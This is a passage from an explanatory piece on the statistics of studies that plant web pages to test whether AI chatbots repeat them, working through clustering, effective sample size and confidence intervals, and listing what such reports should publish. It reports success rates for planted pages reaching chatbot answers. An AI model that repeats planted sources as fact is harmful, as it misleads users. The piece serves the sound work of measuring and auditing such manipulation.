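Guerra and colleagues' 504 answers cover only 56 topics, with nine answers per topic. On 24 of those topics, all nine answers had the same outcome. The planted page appeared in every answer on one topic and in no answers on the other 23. For these 24 topics, the answers after the first few add little information.

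The formula given earlier for repeated answers converts this clustering into an equivalent number of independent answers. The paper reports a clustering of 0.366, so:

504 / (1 + (9 − 1) × 0.366) = 504 / 3.93 ≈ 128

This figure is rough because the regression measures clustering on the log-odds scale, after allowing for visibility and the other factors, while the formula requires the plain correlation between yes-or-no outcomes. Calculating that correlation directly from the paper's results for each topic gives about 0.46, which makes the 504 answers equivalent to about 109 independent ones.

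The success rate is 31% in either case, but the estimate becomes less certain. The Wilson interval runs from 23% to 40% with 109 independent answers, whereas it would run from 27% to 35% with 504. The researchers' regression accounts for the clustering, so the wider interval mainly matters when someone quotes the 31% by itself.

Asking more questions about the same topics would hardly help. If the team had collected 100 answers on each topic instead of nine, the 5,600 answers would give about as much information as 120 independent ones.

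If another team repeated the study with 56 new topics of the same kinds, and the chatbots hadn't changed, its success rate could differ from the first by about 12 percentage points in either direction through chance alone. A result of 22% or 40% would therefore be compatible with the original 31%.

### What should a report publish?

A reader can work out why two tests disagree only if both reports give enough detail. The table lists what a report should include.

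| What to publish | Why it matters for a repeat |
|---|---|
| Every question, word for word, in its original language | Small edits can change the search |
| The date of each answer, and when each test page went up and came down | Pages appear late and linger, and companies make corrections |
| The product, the model version shown, and whether the tester used the app or the API | They can behave differently under one name |
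| Search, memory, account, location and device settings | Each can change the sources |
| The full text of every answer, with its links | Others can code the answers again |
| The coding rules, with borderline examples | One answer can count as a repetition or a debunk |
| Answers from before publication, and from control topics | They show what the chatbot says without the page |
| Topics that never worked, refusals, errors and excluded answers | Leaving them out inflates the success rate |

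Some recent studies come close to this. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues released their questions, answers and code, and reported excluding 653 failed requests. Guerra and colleagues published the result for every topic, including the 23 on which the planted page never appeared. Without those 23 topics, nobody could have calculated the correlation of 0.46. NPR explained its coding rules in enough detail for readers to judge Google's objections to them. NewsGuard, by contrast, didn't publish all its prompts.

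The drawback of full publication is that it gives companies a list of questions to fix. One solution is to publish a random half of the topics and share the other half only with researchers who want to repeat the test. If chatbots later improve only on the published half, the companies have probably corrected particular answers, or the chatbots have found the report. If they improve equally on both halves, the improvement is probably more general.
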